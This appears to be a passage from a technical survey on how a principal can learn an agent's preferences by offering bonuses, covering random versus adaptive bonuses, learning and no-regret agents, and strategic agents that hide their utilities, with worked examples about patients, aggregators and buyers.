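Suppose the patient needs between −0.5 and 1.5 dollars, and the provider offers either 0.5 or 1 dollar. We call a week reluctant if the patient needs more than 0.5 dollars, which happens half of the time.

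| How the provider chooses the bonus | Patient accepts 0.5 | Patient accepts 1 |
|---|---|---|
| By coin toss | 50% | 75% |
| 1 dollar in three quarters of reluctant weeks and one quarter of the others | 75% | 62.5% |
| 1 dollar in all reluctant weeks and no others | 100% | 50% |

Under the coin toss, the acceptance rate is one half at 0.5 dollars, the correct median. Under the third policy, it is one half at 1 dollar, so the principal would estimate the threshold at twice its true value. The principal would also wrongly conclude that higher payments make the patient less likely to accept. More weeks of data under the same policy would not correct these errors.

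The principal can correct the second row if it recorded which weeks were reluctant. In reluctant weeks the patient never accepts 0.5 dollars and accepts 1 dollar half of the time. In the other weeks the patient always accepts both. Since the two kinds of week are equally common, the average acceptance rates are 50 and 75 per cent, the same as under the coin toss. This correction works because the bonus varied randomly within each kind of week. Under the third policy it did not, so the principal cannot correct that row without further assumptions.

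Basing each offer on earlier answers, as in bisection, does not cause this bias if the errors are independent across offers. But if a patient's reluctance lasts several weeks, raising the bonus after every refusal again puts the largest bonuses in the weeks when the patient is most reluctant.

If the bonuses were not random, an analyst can look for another source of variation. Magnac and Maurin mention studies that use a child's date of birth within the year as the special regressor for schooling, since it affects results in primary school but is plausibly unrelated to ability. The control function approach instead models how the bonuses were set, then uses the part of the bonuses that the model doesn't explain to correct for their link with the errors. *Partial Identification in Nonseparable Binary Response Models with Endogenous Regressors* (2021) surveys such approaches and studies the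 bounds available under weaker assumptions.

### Errors, changing tastes and mixed populations

If patients accept 0.5 dollars half of the time, they may be making errors around fixed thresholds, their tastes may change from month to month, or some may always need 0.2 dollars while others always need 0.8. If each patient answers only once, random bonuses reveal how the amounts needed are distributed, but not why they vary. This may be enough to predict the average response to a new payment, but it is not enough to decide how much to pay each patient.

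Repeating an offer to the same patient can separate the three cases. Suppose errors are independent between offers, and changing tastes last about a month before switching at random between thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8. The provider offers 0.5 dollars twice on the same day and once several months later.

| Reason for the variation | Patient accepts the first offer | Same answer that day | Same answer months later |
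|---|---|---|---|
| Errors around 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Changing tastes | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Mixed population | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The comparison works only if patients do not repeat their first answer just to appear consistent. The principal also cannot use it to tell a day-long error from a day-long change in taste, since both produce the same choices at every bonus. To tell them apart, the principal needs information other than the choices, such as whether the patient later regrets them.

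If the agent's tastes drift, the principal should keep randomising the bonuses so that it can estimate the median threshold separately for each period. If it instead offers low bonuses in spring and high ones in autumn, it can't separate the effect of the bonus from the change in tastes. The principal can also use random bonuses to test whether taking an option changes the agent's later tastes. A patient who took the pills last month may be more likely to take them this month out of habit, or because they have always disliked them less. A random bonus last month affected that month's choice but not the patient's original tastes. So if patients who were offered larger bonuses last month take more pills this month than others with the same current bonuses, their earlier choices or payments must have changed their behaviour.

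For a mixed population, the share that accepts a bonus equals the share of people whose threshold is below it. Random bonuses therefore reveal the distribution of thresholds, but only within the bonus range. Gaillac and Gautier (2021), in *Nonparametric classes for identification in random coefficients models when regressors have limited variation*, show that a narrower range, or even discrete values, can identify the whole distribution under conditions that limit how common extreme tastes are. The distribution still doesn't show which person has which threshold. If a population is split evenly between thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8, paying everyone the average of 0.5 overpays half of them and is too little for the other half.

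With several observations per person, the principal can also study influences that everyone shares without estimating each person's baseline. *Semiparametric Analysis of Random Effects Linear Models from Binary Panel Data* (Manski, 1987) adapts maximum score to do this. The method allows any fixed differences between people, as long as the distribution of each person's errors stays the same over time.

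Some refusals have nothing to do with utility, because the person never considered the option. *Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration* (2019) finds that an analyst can still identify the shape of the taste distribution within the range of the observed variation, but can only partially identify its scale if that range is too short. For example, if 20 per cent of patients refuse the largest bonus, they may all have higher thresholds, or they may not have read the offer. If the provider keeps raising the bonus and acceptance levels off at 80 per cent, inattention becomes the more plausible explanation.

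## What if the agent is still learning how to choose?

If an agent's errors are independent between offers, the principal can average them out by repeating an offer. But the errors of an agent that is still learning depend on the bonuses and choices of earlier rounds, so the agent may just make the same mistake again when the principal repeats an offer.

Suppose an agent values option 1 at 0.4 and option 2 at 0 but doesn't know this yet. It keeps a running total of what each option would have earned so far, including bonuses, and takes the option with the larger total. For 100 rounds the principal offers no bonus, and option 1 gains a lead of 40. The principal then offers 0.6 on option 2, which makes it better by 0.2 a round, so it needs 200 rounds to catch up. Until then, the agent keeps choosing option 1. A principal that repeated the offer 150 times would conclude that the threshold bonus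 is above 0.6, although it is 0.4. If the principal had started by offering 0.6, the agent would have accepted almost at once.

The agent in this example does nothing unreasonable. Over the 300 rounds it earns 120, the same as if it had taken option 2 every time, so its regret against the best fixed option is zero.

To learn anything from such an agent, the principal needs some limit on the agent's mistakes. Researchers have studied two kinds of limit, one on how often the agent chooses the wrong option and one on the total utility it loses by doing so.

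### Minimising the slack

In *When the Agent Learns Too*, Dogan and colleagues drop their earlier assumption that the agent knows its utilities. Each option gives the agent a random reward, and the option's utility is its average reward. The agent therefore faces a bandit problem of its own, while the principal still sees only the choices.

Since a learning agent makes mistakes, the consistent set will soon be empty. The new estimator gives each choice some slack. If the agent took option i, the slack of a candidate vector s for that offer is

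max_a (s_a + b_a) − (s_i + b_i)

This slack is how much the agent would have given up by taking i if its utilities were s. The estimator picks the utility vector with the smallest total slack over all offers. The principal can find this vector with a linear program. If some vector explains every choice, the smallest total is zero and the estimator returns a point in the consistent set, as before.

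For example, suppose the threshold bonus for option 2 is 0.45 and the principal offers 0.1, 0.2, and so on up to 0.9. The agent mistakenly accepts 0.2 and answers every other offer correctly, so no threshold fits all nine answers. A threshold of 0.45 has a total slack of 0.25, all from the mistake. Any threshold between 0.3 and 0.4 has a total slack of 0.2, the minimum, so the estimator returns a number in that range. This estimate is slightly too low, but the earlier method would have given no estimate. Manski's maximum score estimator counts mistakes instead of adding up their sizes, so it would return a number between 0.4 and 0.5 here. However, minimising a count is computationally harder than solving a linear program.

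With two options, the estimated threshold is the bonus that minimizes the slack, where the number of acceptances at lower bonuses equals the number of refusals at higher ones. Mistakes in opposite directions therefore tend to cancel, while mistakes in one direction bias the estimate. Suppose the true threshold is 0.4, the bonus is uniform between 0 and 1, and the agent randomly refuses one in ten of the offers it should accept. With unlimited data, the estimate is 0.46, or 0.406 if the agent refuses only one in a hundred of those offers. The estimator converges to the true threshold only if one-sided mistakes become rarer over time.

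### The limit on wrong choices

Dogan and colleagues assume that they do. From some round on, the probability that the agent takes a wrong option in round t is at most

k √(log 2t) / √t

for some constant k of at least 1. With k = 1, the limit is 23 per cent in round 100 and 3.1 per cent in round 10,000. The assumption starts to apply when the formula falls below 1, which happens in round 2 for k = 1, in round 142 for k = 5 and in round 729 for k = 10. A slow learner therefore delays the principal too.

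The guarantee comes from comparing the total slack of the true utilities with the total slack that random offers add to a wrong vector. The true utilities have some slack because the agent makes mistakes, but the assumption implies that the expected total grows no faster than √(t log t). Each random offer adds expected slack of at least a constant times β³ to a vector at distance β from the truth. The estimator can rule out that vector once its total is well above that of the true utilities, so the number of random offers has to grow faster than √(t log t). The policy in the first paper makes only about L log T random offers in T rounds, which is too few. Under the new policy, the number grows like t raised to a power between 1/2 and 3/4.

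In its other rounds, the new policy, like the old one, offers the estimated threshold bonus plus an allowance. Dogan and colleagues state that its regret relative to a principal with full knowledge grows roughly like T^(11/12), apart from a logarithmic factor. With that factor included, going from 10,000 rounds to a million would multiply the total regret by about 83, compared with 100 for a policy that never improved.

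As in the first paper, the propositions behind this result fail for vectors at the edge of the allowed set, and the direct proof given earlier can replace them. By the same argument, a correct answer to a random offer gives a rival vector an expected slack of at least

(ρ²/8W) · (m/2W)^(n−1)

where ρ is the rival's largest error in any utility difference. This grows with the square of the error instead of its cube, and the principal can calculate the constant.

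The published proof also treats the agent's mistakes as unrelated to the bonuses, but a learning agent errs mostly when two totals are close, and those offers reveal small differences in utility. In the earlier example with a gap of 0.4 and bonuses between 0 and 3, about 2.8 per cent of random offers can rule out a gap of 0.5. With k = 1, the assumption still allows mistakes in 3.1 per cent of rounds after 10,000 rounds, so the agent could get every one of those informative offers wrong. For any fixed error, mistakes eventually become rarer than informative offers, so the principal still learns, but possibly much later than the formula suggests.

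### An agent that explores at random

To show that the assumption is reasonable, Dogan and colleagues prove that a simple epsilon-greedy agent meets it. This agent first tries each option once. After that, in each round t, it picks an option at random with probability proportional to 1/√t, and otherwise picks the option whose average reward so far plus bonus is highest.

The agent can choose the wrong option in three situations. The first is when it explores, which it does at a rate that fits the assumed limit. The second is when it exploits and the principal offers an estimated threshold plus an allowance. The allowance puts the intended option clearly ahead, so a small error in the agent's averages rarely changes its choice. The third is when it exploits and the principal makes a random offer. Two totals may then nearly tie, and the bound on the agent's mistakes falls only like t^(−1/4),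 apart from a logarithmic factor. The principal makes random offers rarely enough that this case still fits the limit on average. The proof uses induction because the principal's estimate in each round depends on the agent's mistakes in earlier rounds.

The principal learns from the random offers, and in those rounds the proved bound on mistakes is weaker than the one the estimator's guarantee uses. The average obscures this mismatch. Since the weaker bound also goes to zero, the mismatch again affects the speed of learning more than the final result.

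Random bonuses also help the agent learn. An agent that had bad luck with an option on its first try might avoid it for a long time. Its choices would then reflect its mistaken belief instead of the option's true average reward. A large bonus makes the agent try the option again.

### The energy-storage simulation

Dogan and colleagues tested the policy on a simulated electricity market. The principal is a utility company, and the agent is an aggregator, a firm that pools many customers' batteries. The utility pays the aggregator to hold some of the batteries' capacity in reserve each hour. For instance, a thousand electric cars that each draw 2 kilowatts could provide up to 2 megawatts. Each option is a range of reserved capacity, such as 0.5 to 1 megawatt, and the aggregator's profit from it varies with the weather, demand and market prices.

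The simulation used menus of 5 and 10 options and contracts of 1,000 to 40,000 hours, with five runs of each combination. The aggregator's average profits were known to lie between −20 and 50 dollars, and the bonuses could range from −20 to 60, so D was 70 and the margin was 10. The aggregator followed the epsilon-greedy algorithm and explored constantly for the first 100 hours, while the company explored constantly for the first 214 hours and then less and less. By its policy's formula, the company makes about 800 random offers in a contract of 1,000 hours and about 11,800 in one of 40,000 hours. At the end of the longest contract, one offer in five is still random.

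With both five and ten options, the estimated utilities came closer to the true ones as the contracts grew longer. The payments also approached those a fully informed company would make, though this was harder with ten options. The company's regret grew more slowly than the length of the contract.

These results support the estimator but provide little evidence for the theoretical guarantee. The formula for the allowance contains the factor (3D + m)^n, which for five options is 220⁵, or about 500 billion. Even with k = 1, the allowance would be more than 70 trillion dollars an hour, while no bonus could exceed 60 dollars, so the payments that converged in the simulation cannot have included it. The same problem arises with only two options, D = 2 and m = 1, where the allowance is still above 4,000 after a million rounds.

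### Agents with no regret

The other approach limits how much the agent loses through its mistakes. A no-regret agent earns almost as much, on average, as it would have earned from the best fixed option in hindsight. Typical learning algorithms keep the total shortfall, called regret, below C√T after T rounds, for some constant C. One of them, multiplicative weights, takes each option with a probability that grows exponentially with the total that option would have earned so far. If each round's earnings lie between 0 and 1, its C is √(log n) for n options, or about 0.8 for two and 1.5 for ten. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024) also cites some empirical support for the no-regret assumption, from studies of large auction datasets in which bidders behaved broadly as no-regret learners would.

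Such an agent can still take a slightly worse option very often. With C = 1, it may lose up to 100 over 10,000 rounds, so in every round it could take an option that is worse by 0.01. The principal therefore needs many rounds to detect small differences in utility.

*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a lower bound. Any method needs at least C²/(4ε²) rounds to learn the utilities to within ε, because until then the agent's average regret may exceed 2ε. For C = 1 and a precision of 0.001, that is 250,000 rounds. When the agent never erred, bisection found a threshold to the same precision in ten offers. The paper also shows that the number of rounds must grow almost in proportion to n, the number of options, because one choice conveys at most log₂ n bits.

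### Lowering the bonus on whatever the agent takes

Zhang and colleagues' own method treats the principal and the agent as opponents in a zero-sum game. The agent wants a high total of utility plus bonus, and the principal wants to keep that total low. All utilities lie between 0 and 1. The principal may offer a bonus between 0 and 2 on each option, but the bonuses must average 1.

Under this rule, the principal does best by making all the options equally attractive, because otherwise the agent could take one whose total was above average. At equilibrium, each bonus is therefore 1 minus the difference between the option's utility and the average utility. For an agent with utilities (0, 0.4, −0.2), shifted if necessary to fit the range, the bonuses are about (1.07, 0.67, 1.27). Every total is then about 1.07, and the differences between the bonuses are exactly the utility differences with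 the sign reversed.

The principal can find these bonuses without knowing the utilities. It starts with a bonus of 1 on every option. After each round, it lowers the chosen option's bonus by √(n/T), then raises all the bonuses equally to bring their average back to 1 (with a correction if any leaves the allowed range). With n = 3 options and T = 10,000 rounds, the step is about 0.017. If the agent chooses option 2 in the first round, the next bonuses are about (1.006, 0.988, 1.006). At the end, the principal averages each option's bonus over all rounds and reverses the sign.

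The averages converge because both sides are no-regret learners, and the average play of two such learners approaches an equilibrium in any zero-sum game. Zhang and colleagues prove that reaching precision ε takes at most on the order of (n³ + C²n²)/ε² rounds. This bound depends on ε in the same way as the lower bound, but grows faster with the number of options.

The agent's memory does no harm here. In the opening example, option 1 built up a lead of 40 because the principal kept the same favourable conditions for 100 rounds. Now any option the agent keeps taking becomes less attractive. In a zero-sum game the two sides' regrets can't add up to less than zero, so the agent can't beat the best fixed option by more than the principal's regret, which is at most on the order of √(nT).

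The method requires paying the agent a bonus of around 1 in a typical round. Zhang and colleagues show that the smallest possible total payment equals the smallest possible number of rounds up to a constant factor, so no method can avoid a large total payment.

### Testing two bonuses at a time

*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) returns to bisection and adapts it to no-regret agents. The method finds the threshold bonus for one option at a time. It keeps a bracket, an interval that is certain to contain the threshold, and narrows it in steps. Since utilities lie between 0 and 1, the first bracket runs from 0 to 1.

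In step k, let γ_k be a quarter of the bracket's width. The principal tests two bonuses on the target option, one γ_k below the midpoint of the bracket and one γ_k above it, with no bonus on the other options. It keeps each bonus in place for

N_k = 16C²/γ_k²

rounds, rounded up. If the agent takes the target option in at least three quarters of these rounds, the principal labels the bonus as high enough. If the agent takes it in at most a quarter of them, the principal labels the bonus as too low. Anything in between is inconclusive.

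Suppose C = 1 and the true threshold is 0.4. In the first step γ is 0.25, so the principal tests bonuses of 0.25 and 0.75 for 256 rounds each. In each test the agent's regret is at most √256 = 16.

At a bonus of 0.75, the target option is better than the agent's favourite by 0.35, so the agent loses 0.35 each time it refuses. The limit on its total loss allows at most 45 refusals, so it takes the option at least 211 times, more than the 192 needed for the label "high enough".

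At a bonus of 0.25, the option is worse by 0.15, so the agent can take it at most 106 times. If the agent takes it 64 times or fewer, the principal labels the bonus too low. If the agent takes it 65 to 106 times, the test is inconclusive.

The labels allow for some error. An agent that took the option in at least 192 rounds and lost at most 16 in total lost at most 16/192 = 0.083 each time, so the threshold is at most 0.75 + 0.083 = 0.833. By the same reasoning, the label "too low" at 0.25 would show that the threshold is at least 0.167. The new bracket runs from 0.167 to 0.833 if both tests are conclusive, and from 0 to 0.833 if only the upper one is. In the second case, the next step tests 0.208 and 0.625 for 369 rounds each.

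At least one of the two tests is always conclusive. The two bonuses are 2γ_k apart, so the threshold is at least γ_k away from one of them. In that test, each wrong choice loses the agent at least γ_k in utility, and N_k is just large enough that the limit on the agent's total loss keeps wrong choices to at most a quarter of the rounds. Whichever test is conclusive, the bracket shrinks to at most five sixths of its width.

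Each test takes more rounds as the bracket narrows, so the last few steps account for most of the total. The steps add up to at most about 1,680 C²/ε² rounds per option to narrow the bracket to width ε, and on the order of nC²/ε² rounds for all n options. Doubling the number of options therefore doubles this bound, while it multiplies the bound for the zero-sum method by four to eight. Zhang and colleagues considered a bisection with repeated tests and estimated that it would need an extra factor of log(1/ε). Yorulmaz and Başar avoid this factor by keeping the early tests short.

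The guaranteed numbers of rounds are large. With C = 1, a bracket of width 0.1 may take about 168,000 rounds per option. The first step alone takes 512 rounds, or almost ten years of weekly payments to a patient. The method suits software that makes thousands of choices a day.

The principal needs only one test per step. Yorulmaz and Başar prove that an inconclusive test places the threshold within γ_k of the tested bonus, but they don't use this to narrow the bracket. If the principal tests only the midpoint, an inconclusive result halves the bracket, and a conclusive one reduces it to at most seven twelfths of its width. By this report's own calculation, the total falls from about 1,680 to about 390 C²/ε² rounds per option, or 39,000 in the example.

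Both versions require the principal to know C or an upper limit on it. Suppose C is 2 but the principal assumes it is 1, and the threshold is 0.9. At a bonus of 0.75, the agent can take the option in 213 of 256 rounds, so the principal may wrongly conclude that the threshold is at most 0.833. The zero-sum method doesn't use C, although how long it takes still depends on C.

### Why each test needs a fresh start

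These calculations assume that the agent's regret is at most C√N within each test. A limit on its total regret over all rounds would not be enough, because an agent that did well in earlier rounds could make many mistakes in the current test and still stay within the limit. Zhang and colleagues point out that if the agent's regret is −K against every option, the principal may learn nothing from its choices in the next K rounds.

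Suppose the agent that follows running totals again has a threshold of 0.4, and the principal tests the bonus of 0.75 first. After 256 rounds, the target option is ahead by about 90. When the bonus drops to 0.25, that lead shrinks by only 0.15 a round, so the agent would take about 600 rounds to switch. The test ends after 256 rounds, and the agent has accepted in all of them, so the principal concludes that the threshold is at most 0.333. This bracket excludes 0.4, and since brackets only shrink, no later test can correct the error. The agent's regret over the 512 rounds is still zero.

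Yorulmaz and Başar prevent this by giving each test its own context, a signal of which learning environment the agent is in. They assume that the agent learns separately in each context, starting from nothing. For a bracket of width 0.1, the method may need up to 26 contexts per option.

Whether this assumption is realistic depends on the agent. The owner of a bidding program could restart it for every test. But a patient who hears that a new payment scheme has begun will still remember last month's side effects and may keep the same habits. Yorulmaz and Başar call relaxing the assumption an important open problem.

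Longer tests are a poor substitute for fresh contexts. One option can gain a lead over another of up to 1 per round. If the better option in a later test gains only γ_k per round, it can take up to 1/γ_k rounds to undo each round of that lead. With γ_k = 0.025, a test might have to be 40 times as long as all the earlier ones combined. If the agent carries its habits over from one test to the next, the principal would do better to use the zero-sum method, which needs no signals when there is only one agent.

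### Several agents

Both methods extend to games, in which each agent's utility also depends on what the others do. To learn one agent's utilities, the principal pays each of the others 2 for taking a chosen action. Since utilities lie between 0 and 1, that action is then better than any other by at least 1, so a no-regret agent departs from it in at most C√N of N rounds. Meanwhile, the principal tests the remaining agent. It repeats this for every agent and every combination of the others' actions. In Yorulmaz and Başar's version, the total number of rounds is on the order of C²/ε² times the number of possible combinations of actions and the cube of the number of agents. The tests have to be longer because the other agents sometimes stray. With two agents and C = 1, each test in the first step takes 9,216 rounds instead of 256. As with a single agent, each agent's utilities are identified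 only up to an additive constant, but in a game there is a separate constant for each combination of the others' actions. For example, if an agent gained an extra 0.2 whenever its neighbour took a certain action, whatever it did itself, this would not affect its choices, and no payments for its own actions could reveal it.

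## Can the agent conceal its utilities?

A learning agent sometimes chooses a worse option by mistake. An agent that knows its utilities may do so on purpose, to make the principal believe it needs larger bonuses. In the basic model, the principal cannot detect this deception.

Suppose the agent picks a false utility vector before the first offer and always takes the option that would be best under it. Whatever bonuses the principal offers, this agent makes the same choices as an honest agent with those utilities. This holds even if the principal bases each offer on earlier choices, because both agents make the same first choice, so they receive the same second offer, and so on. The pretender therefore also passes the cycle test. Choices under bonuses identify the utilities that the agent acts on, which are its true utilities only if it has no reason to pretend.

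The principal needs outside information to narrow the range of possible lies. If the principal knows the limit D, the agent cannot pretend to have a gap larger than D. If the provider trusts the utility formula for statin patients, the average patient can lie only about k, the benefit they expect from the drug. Acting as if k were 1.5 instead of about 2.08 would still raise the patient's threshold bonus for the 60 per cent level from $0.483 to $0.686 a week.

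### What the agent can gain

Dogan and colleagues give an example with three options, worth (0, 4, 3) to the agent and (1, 8, 2) to the principal. Both prefer option 2, so the principal pays no bonus and gets 8, while the agent gets 4.

Now the agent pretends that its utilities are (0, 4, 9.5). Without bonuses it takes option 3, which brings the principal only 2. The principal infers that the threshold bonus for option 2 is 5.5 and pays it, because 8 − 5.5 = 2.5 is more than 2. The agent then takes option 2, which it actually prefers even without a bonus, and gets 9.5. Pretending has raised the agent's information rent (its gain from the principal's ignorance) by 5.5.

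The example relies on the agent breaking a tie in favour of option 2, because a bonus of exactly 5.5 gives options 2 and 3 the same pretended total of 9.5. Dogan and colleagues avoid the tie in their general proof by using a slightly larger bonus. With a bonus of 5.75, for instance, the principal still gets 2.25 and the agent gets 9.75.

Other lies have different results. The table assumes that the principal pays exactly the threshold bonus whenever this is profitable, and that the agent breaks ties by choosing the option with the bonus.

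| Pretended utilities | Bonus on option 2 | Principal gets | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 4, 3), the truth | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| (0, 4, 5) | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| (0, 4, 9.5) | 5.5 | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| (0, 4, 11) | none | 2 | 3 |
| (10.9, 4, 3) | 6.9 | 1.1 | 10.9 |

In the fourth row, the agent exaggerates too much. Option 2 would now cost the principal 7 and leave it only 1, so the principal stops paying, and the agent has to keep taking option 3 to keep up the pretence. To find the most profitable lie, the agent must know the principal's returns and how the principal sets its bonuses.

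The last row shows a lie that can get the agent a larger bonus than the one Dogan and colleagues construct in their proof. In their lie, the agent pretends that its favourite is the principal's second-best option, which limits the bonus to the difference between the principal's two highest returns, 8 − 2 = 6. If the agent instead pretends to prefer option 1, the principal's worst, it can push the bonus up to almost 7.

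Dogan and colleagues consider such sophistication rare in practice, and in *When the Agent Learns Too* they assume that the agent neither knows the principal's model nor tries to learn it. But the second row shows that a modest lie requires much less knowledge. The agent gains from any exaggeration small enough that the principal keeps paying. For example, a patient could try this after noticing that refusals lead to higher offers.

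Dogan and colleagues suggest that the principal might avoid some of this cost if it knew the agent's utility values but not which option had which value. Suppose the principal in the example knows that the utilities are 0, 3 and 4 in some order. The agent can still pretend that its utilities are (4, 0, 3). Under the same payment rule, it then receives a bonus of 4 on option 2, for a total of 8. This reduces its gain from 6.9 to 4.

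### The ratchet effect

An agent loses utility whenever it hides its preferences by choosing an option other than its best one. In the example, the agent loses 1 unit of utility when it takes option 3 without a bonus, and it can recover this only through larger bonuses later. If later bonuses do not depend on its choice, it does best to take the option with the highest sum of true utility and bonus.

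If later bonuses depend on the agent's choice, the agent has a reason to conceal its utilities. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole analysed it in 1985 for economic planning, where a firm that does well this year can expect a harder target next year.

For example, suppose a patient's threshold for the higher level of adherence is either 0.2 or 0.8 dollars a week, with equal probability. The provider gains 1.5 dollars from each week at that level, and the programme lasts two weeks. The provider offers 0.5 dollars in the first week. If the patient accepts, the provider concludes that the threshold is 0.2 and pays only that in the second week. If the patient refuses, it pays 0.8. (Assume that patients accept a bonus equal to their threshold.)

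A patient with a threshold of 0.2 who accepts the first offer gains 0.3 in the first week and nothing in the second. By refusing, the patient gains nothing in the first week and 0.6 in the second. Refusing is therefore better unless the patient values next week's money less than half as much as this week's. Patients with a threshold of 0.8 also refuse, so the provider learns nothing from a refusal.

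The provider can try to pay the patient to reveal their threshold. A patient who values a dollar next week at 90 cents today loses 0.54 by revealing a low threshold, so they need a first payment of at least 0.74.

| First bonus | Patients | Provider's average profit over two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | choose honestly | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | think ahead | 0.70 |
| 0.74 | think ahead | 1.38 |
| 0.8 | either | 1.40 |

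If the patients think ahead, the provider does best to pay everyone 0.8 from the start, and it never finds out who would have accepted less.

In a longer programme, the provider may be unable to buy the information. If ten more weeks follow the first, and the patient values every week equally, a patient with a threshold of 0.2 needs a first payment of 6.2 dollars. But a patient with a threshold of 0.8 would also accept that payment and then refuse the low offers that follow, a strategy Laffont and Tirole called take-the-money-and-run. Both kinds of patient accept, so the provider again learns nothing from the first choice.

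### Bonuses that ignore past choices

Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, studied the same conflict between a seller who names a price each round and a single buyer who accepts or refuses it. A buyer who refuses early prices can expect lower ones later. Their motivating example was online advertising, where one advertiser may buy thousands of slots a day, often without a rival bidder.

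A good learning algorithm doesn't protect the seller. If the buyer accepts only very low prices, the algorithm learns to offer only those, and a faster algorithm does so sooner. Its regret against the best fixed price in hindsight stays small because, judging by its past choices, the buyer would have refused any higher price.

If the seller instead draws every price at random, without regard to past answers, the buyer does best to accept exactly the prices below its value. Likewise, bonuses drawn the same way, or fixed in advance, identify the true utilities even of an agent that thinks ahead. But the agent has to believe that its choices won't affect anything it receives later, even after the experiment ends.

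The epsilon-greedy policy does not meet this condition, so the agent has a reason to lie even in the random rounds. Suppose the principal makes N random offers on option 2, uniform between 0 and 1, and then pays the estimated threshold for M rounds. An agent that decides in advance to overstate its threshold by δ refuses some bonuses that it should have accepted. This costs it δ²/2 per random offer on average, and it gains δ in each later round. In total it gains

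Mδ − Nδ²/2

which is largest at δ = M/N, if the bonus range allows a lie of that size. Small lies are cheap because their cost grows with the square of δ. To keep the agent's best lie down to 0.01, the principal would have to make 100 random offers for every round in which it uses the result.

Amin and colleagues prove a more general limit. They define the seller's regret as the revenue that the best fixed price would earn from an honest buyer, minus the seller's actual revenue. All prices and values are between 0 and 1. Let T_γ be the sum of the weights that the buyer gives to the T rounds, with the first round weighted 1. For any pricing algorithm, there is some buyer against whom the regret is at least T_γ/12. If the buyer is perfectly patient, every round has a weight of 1, so T_γ = T and the average regret per round is at least 1/12, however large T is. The seller can still learn such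 a buyer's values from random prices, but cannot use them to bring the average regret below this bound.

This limit does no harm to a principal that only wants to know the utilities. It matters to a provider that wants to reduce its payments, because the agent is honest only as long as the provider will not reduce them.

### A new agent for every offer

The principal can also discourage concealment by making only one offer to each agent. Amin and colleagues point out that earlier research on pricing assumed a new buyer in every round, which removes the motive to lie because the seller uses each answer only against other people. But the motive remains if the agent cares about those people. Patients who expect their relatives to receive offers based on their answers still have a reason to refuse, and so do patients who can enrol again under another name.

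With one answer per patient, the principal also learns only the distribution of thresholds, not which patient has which.

*Learning to Incentivize in Repeated Principal-Agent Problems with Adversarial Agent Arrivals* (2025) examines a related problem in which an agent of one of K types arrives in each round and the principal cannot see the type. The principal already knows how every type responds to every combination of bonuses, and is uncertain only about which type will arrive. In the basic model, the principal is still trying to learn how the agent responds.

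### Slow responses to an impatient agent

If the agent cares less about later rounds, the principal can use its answers as long as it reacts slowly. The simplest algorithm of Amin and colleagues is for a buyer with a fixed value. It starts at a price of 1, lowers the price by a small percentage after each refusal, and leaves it unchanged after each acceptance. For 10,000 rounds, their formula sets the reduction at about 1 per cent. (With bonuses, the principal would start low and raise the bonus slightly after each refusal.)

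Suppose the buyer's value is 0.5 and each round matters to it only 90 per cent as much as the one before, so T_γ is 10. By the theorem, the buyer refuses at most 80 times before accepting a price of at least 0.45, and it keeps accepting from then on. The seller's regret is at most about 530, compared with a best possible revenue of 5,000. The seller also learns that the value lies between the accepted price and 1.11 times that price. If each round instead matters 99.9 per cent as much as the one before, the guarantee is much weaker, and the value could be up to 11 times the accepted price.

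Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, extended this idea to a broad class of games in which a principal moves first and an agent responds. Their principal waits D rounds before it uses any answer. Let γ be the weight of each round relative to the previous one, and let payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Everything the agent can gain from round D onward is then worth at most γ^D/(1 − γ) to it today, so it will not give up more than this in the current round. To keep that amount below ε, a sufficient delay is

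D = log(1/((1 − γ)ε)) / (1 − γ)

rounded up. For ε = 0.01, this gives the following delays.

| Weight of the next round | Delay in rounds |
|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 70 |
| 99 per cent | 922 |
| 99.9 per cent | 11,513 |

A patient who discounts the future by about 5 per cent a year gives next week 99.9 per cent as much weight as this week, so the provider would have to wait about 220 years before using an answer. Delaying the use of answers is practical only for agents that discount the future much more heavily or are likely to leave soon. Haghtalab and colleagues note that the weight can also represent the agent's uncertainty about whether it will take part in later rounds.

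Even with a sufficient delay, the agent may take an option whose total is up to ε below the best. The principal can allow for this by loosening every bound in the consistent set by ε. For example, if ε is 0.01 and the patient refuses 0.3 dollars but accepts 0.5, the threshold lies between 0.29 and 0.51.

The principal can keep acting during the delay by running D copies of its learning algorithm in turn, each of which acts once every D rounds, although this can multiply its regret by D. Working in batches is often more efficient. For pricing, Haghtalab and colleagues achieve regret on the order of √T + T_γ, ignoring logarithmic factors, while the fixed-value algorithm of Amin and colleagues has a bound on the order of T_γ√T.

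These methods require the principal to know how impatient the agent is. A principal that doesn't know can run several copies of a method with increasingly long delays and keep only the possibilities that all the copies allow. Haghtalab and colleagues show that this works for pricing and for games about protecting targets from attack. The agent must also believe the delay is real, and they suggest that a third party could withhold the agent's choices from the principal.

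*Learning to Lead* (Wu, Zhong and Yang, 2025) applies a delay in a harder setting, where the agent's preferences depend on a private type that changes at random from round to round. The principal sees only its own returns and the agent's reported type, which may be false. It can't see the agent's actions or rewards, and it doesn't know how patient the agent is. The delay makes the agent behave almost as if only the current round mattered, and the principal then locates the agent's preferences with a search similar to bisection. The paper proves that the principal's regret grows like √T, apart from logarithmic factors. This result still depends on the agent being impatient. It also doesn't carry over directly to the basic model, where the principal sees choices and receives no reports.

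### An agent that cares what the principal concludes

An agent may want to influence the principal's conclusion even if no bonus depends on it. For example, a patient may want to seem conscientious to the doctor or to hide how much they dislike the treatment. Setting the bonuses at random does not remove this motive, because the principal still infers the agent's utilities from its choices. Making each patient only one offer doesn't remove it either if the doctor knows who gave which answer.

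Each false choice still costs the patient something, however. Suppose a patient would give up V dollars to lower the provider's estimate of their threshold by 1 dollar, and the provider makes N random offers between 0 and 1 dollar. Understating the threshold by δ again costs δ²/2 per offer on average, so the patient does best by understating it by V/N. If V is 10, the estimate is too low by 0.1 dollars after 100 offers and by 0.01 after 1,000. The provider can reduce the error by making more offers, but the offers must involve real money, because false answers to hypothetical questions cost the patient nothing. If the estimate decides whether the patient keeps their insurance, V may be in the thousands, and the provider could not make enough offers.

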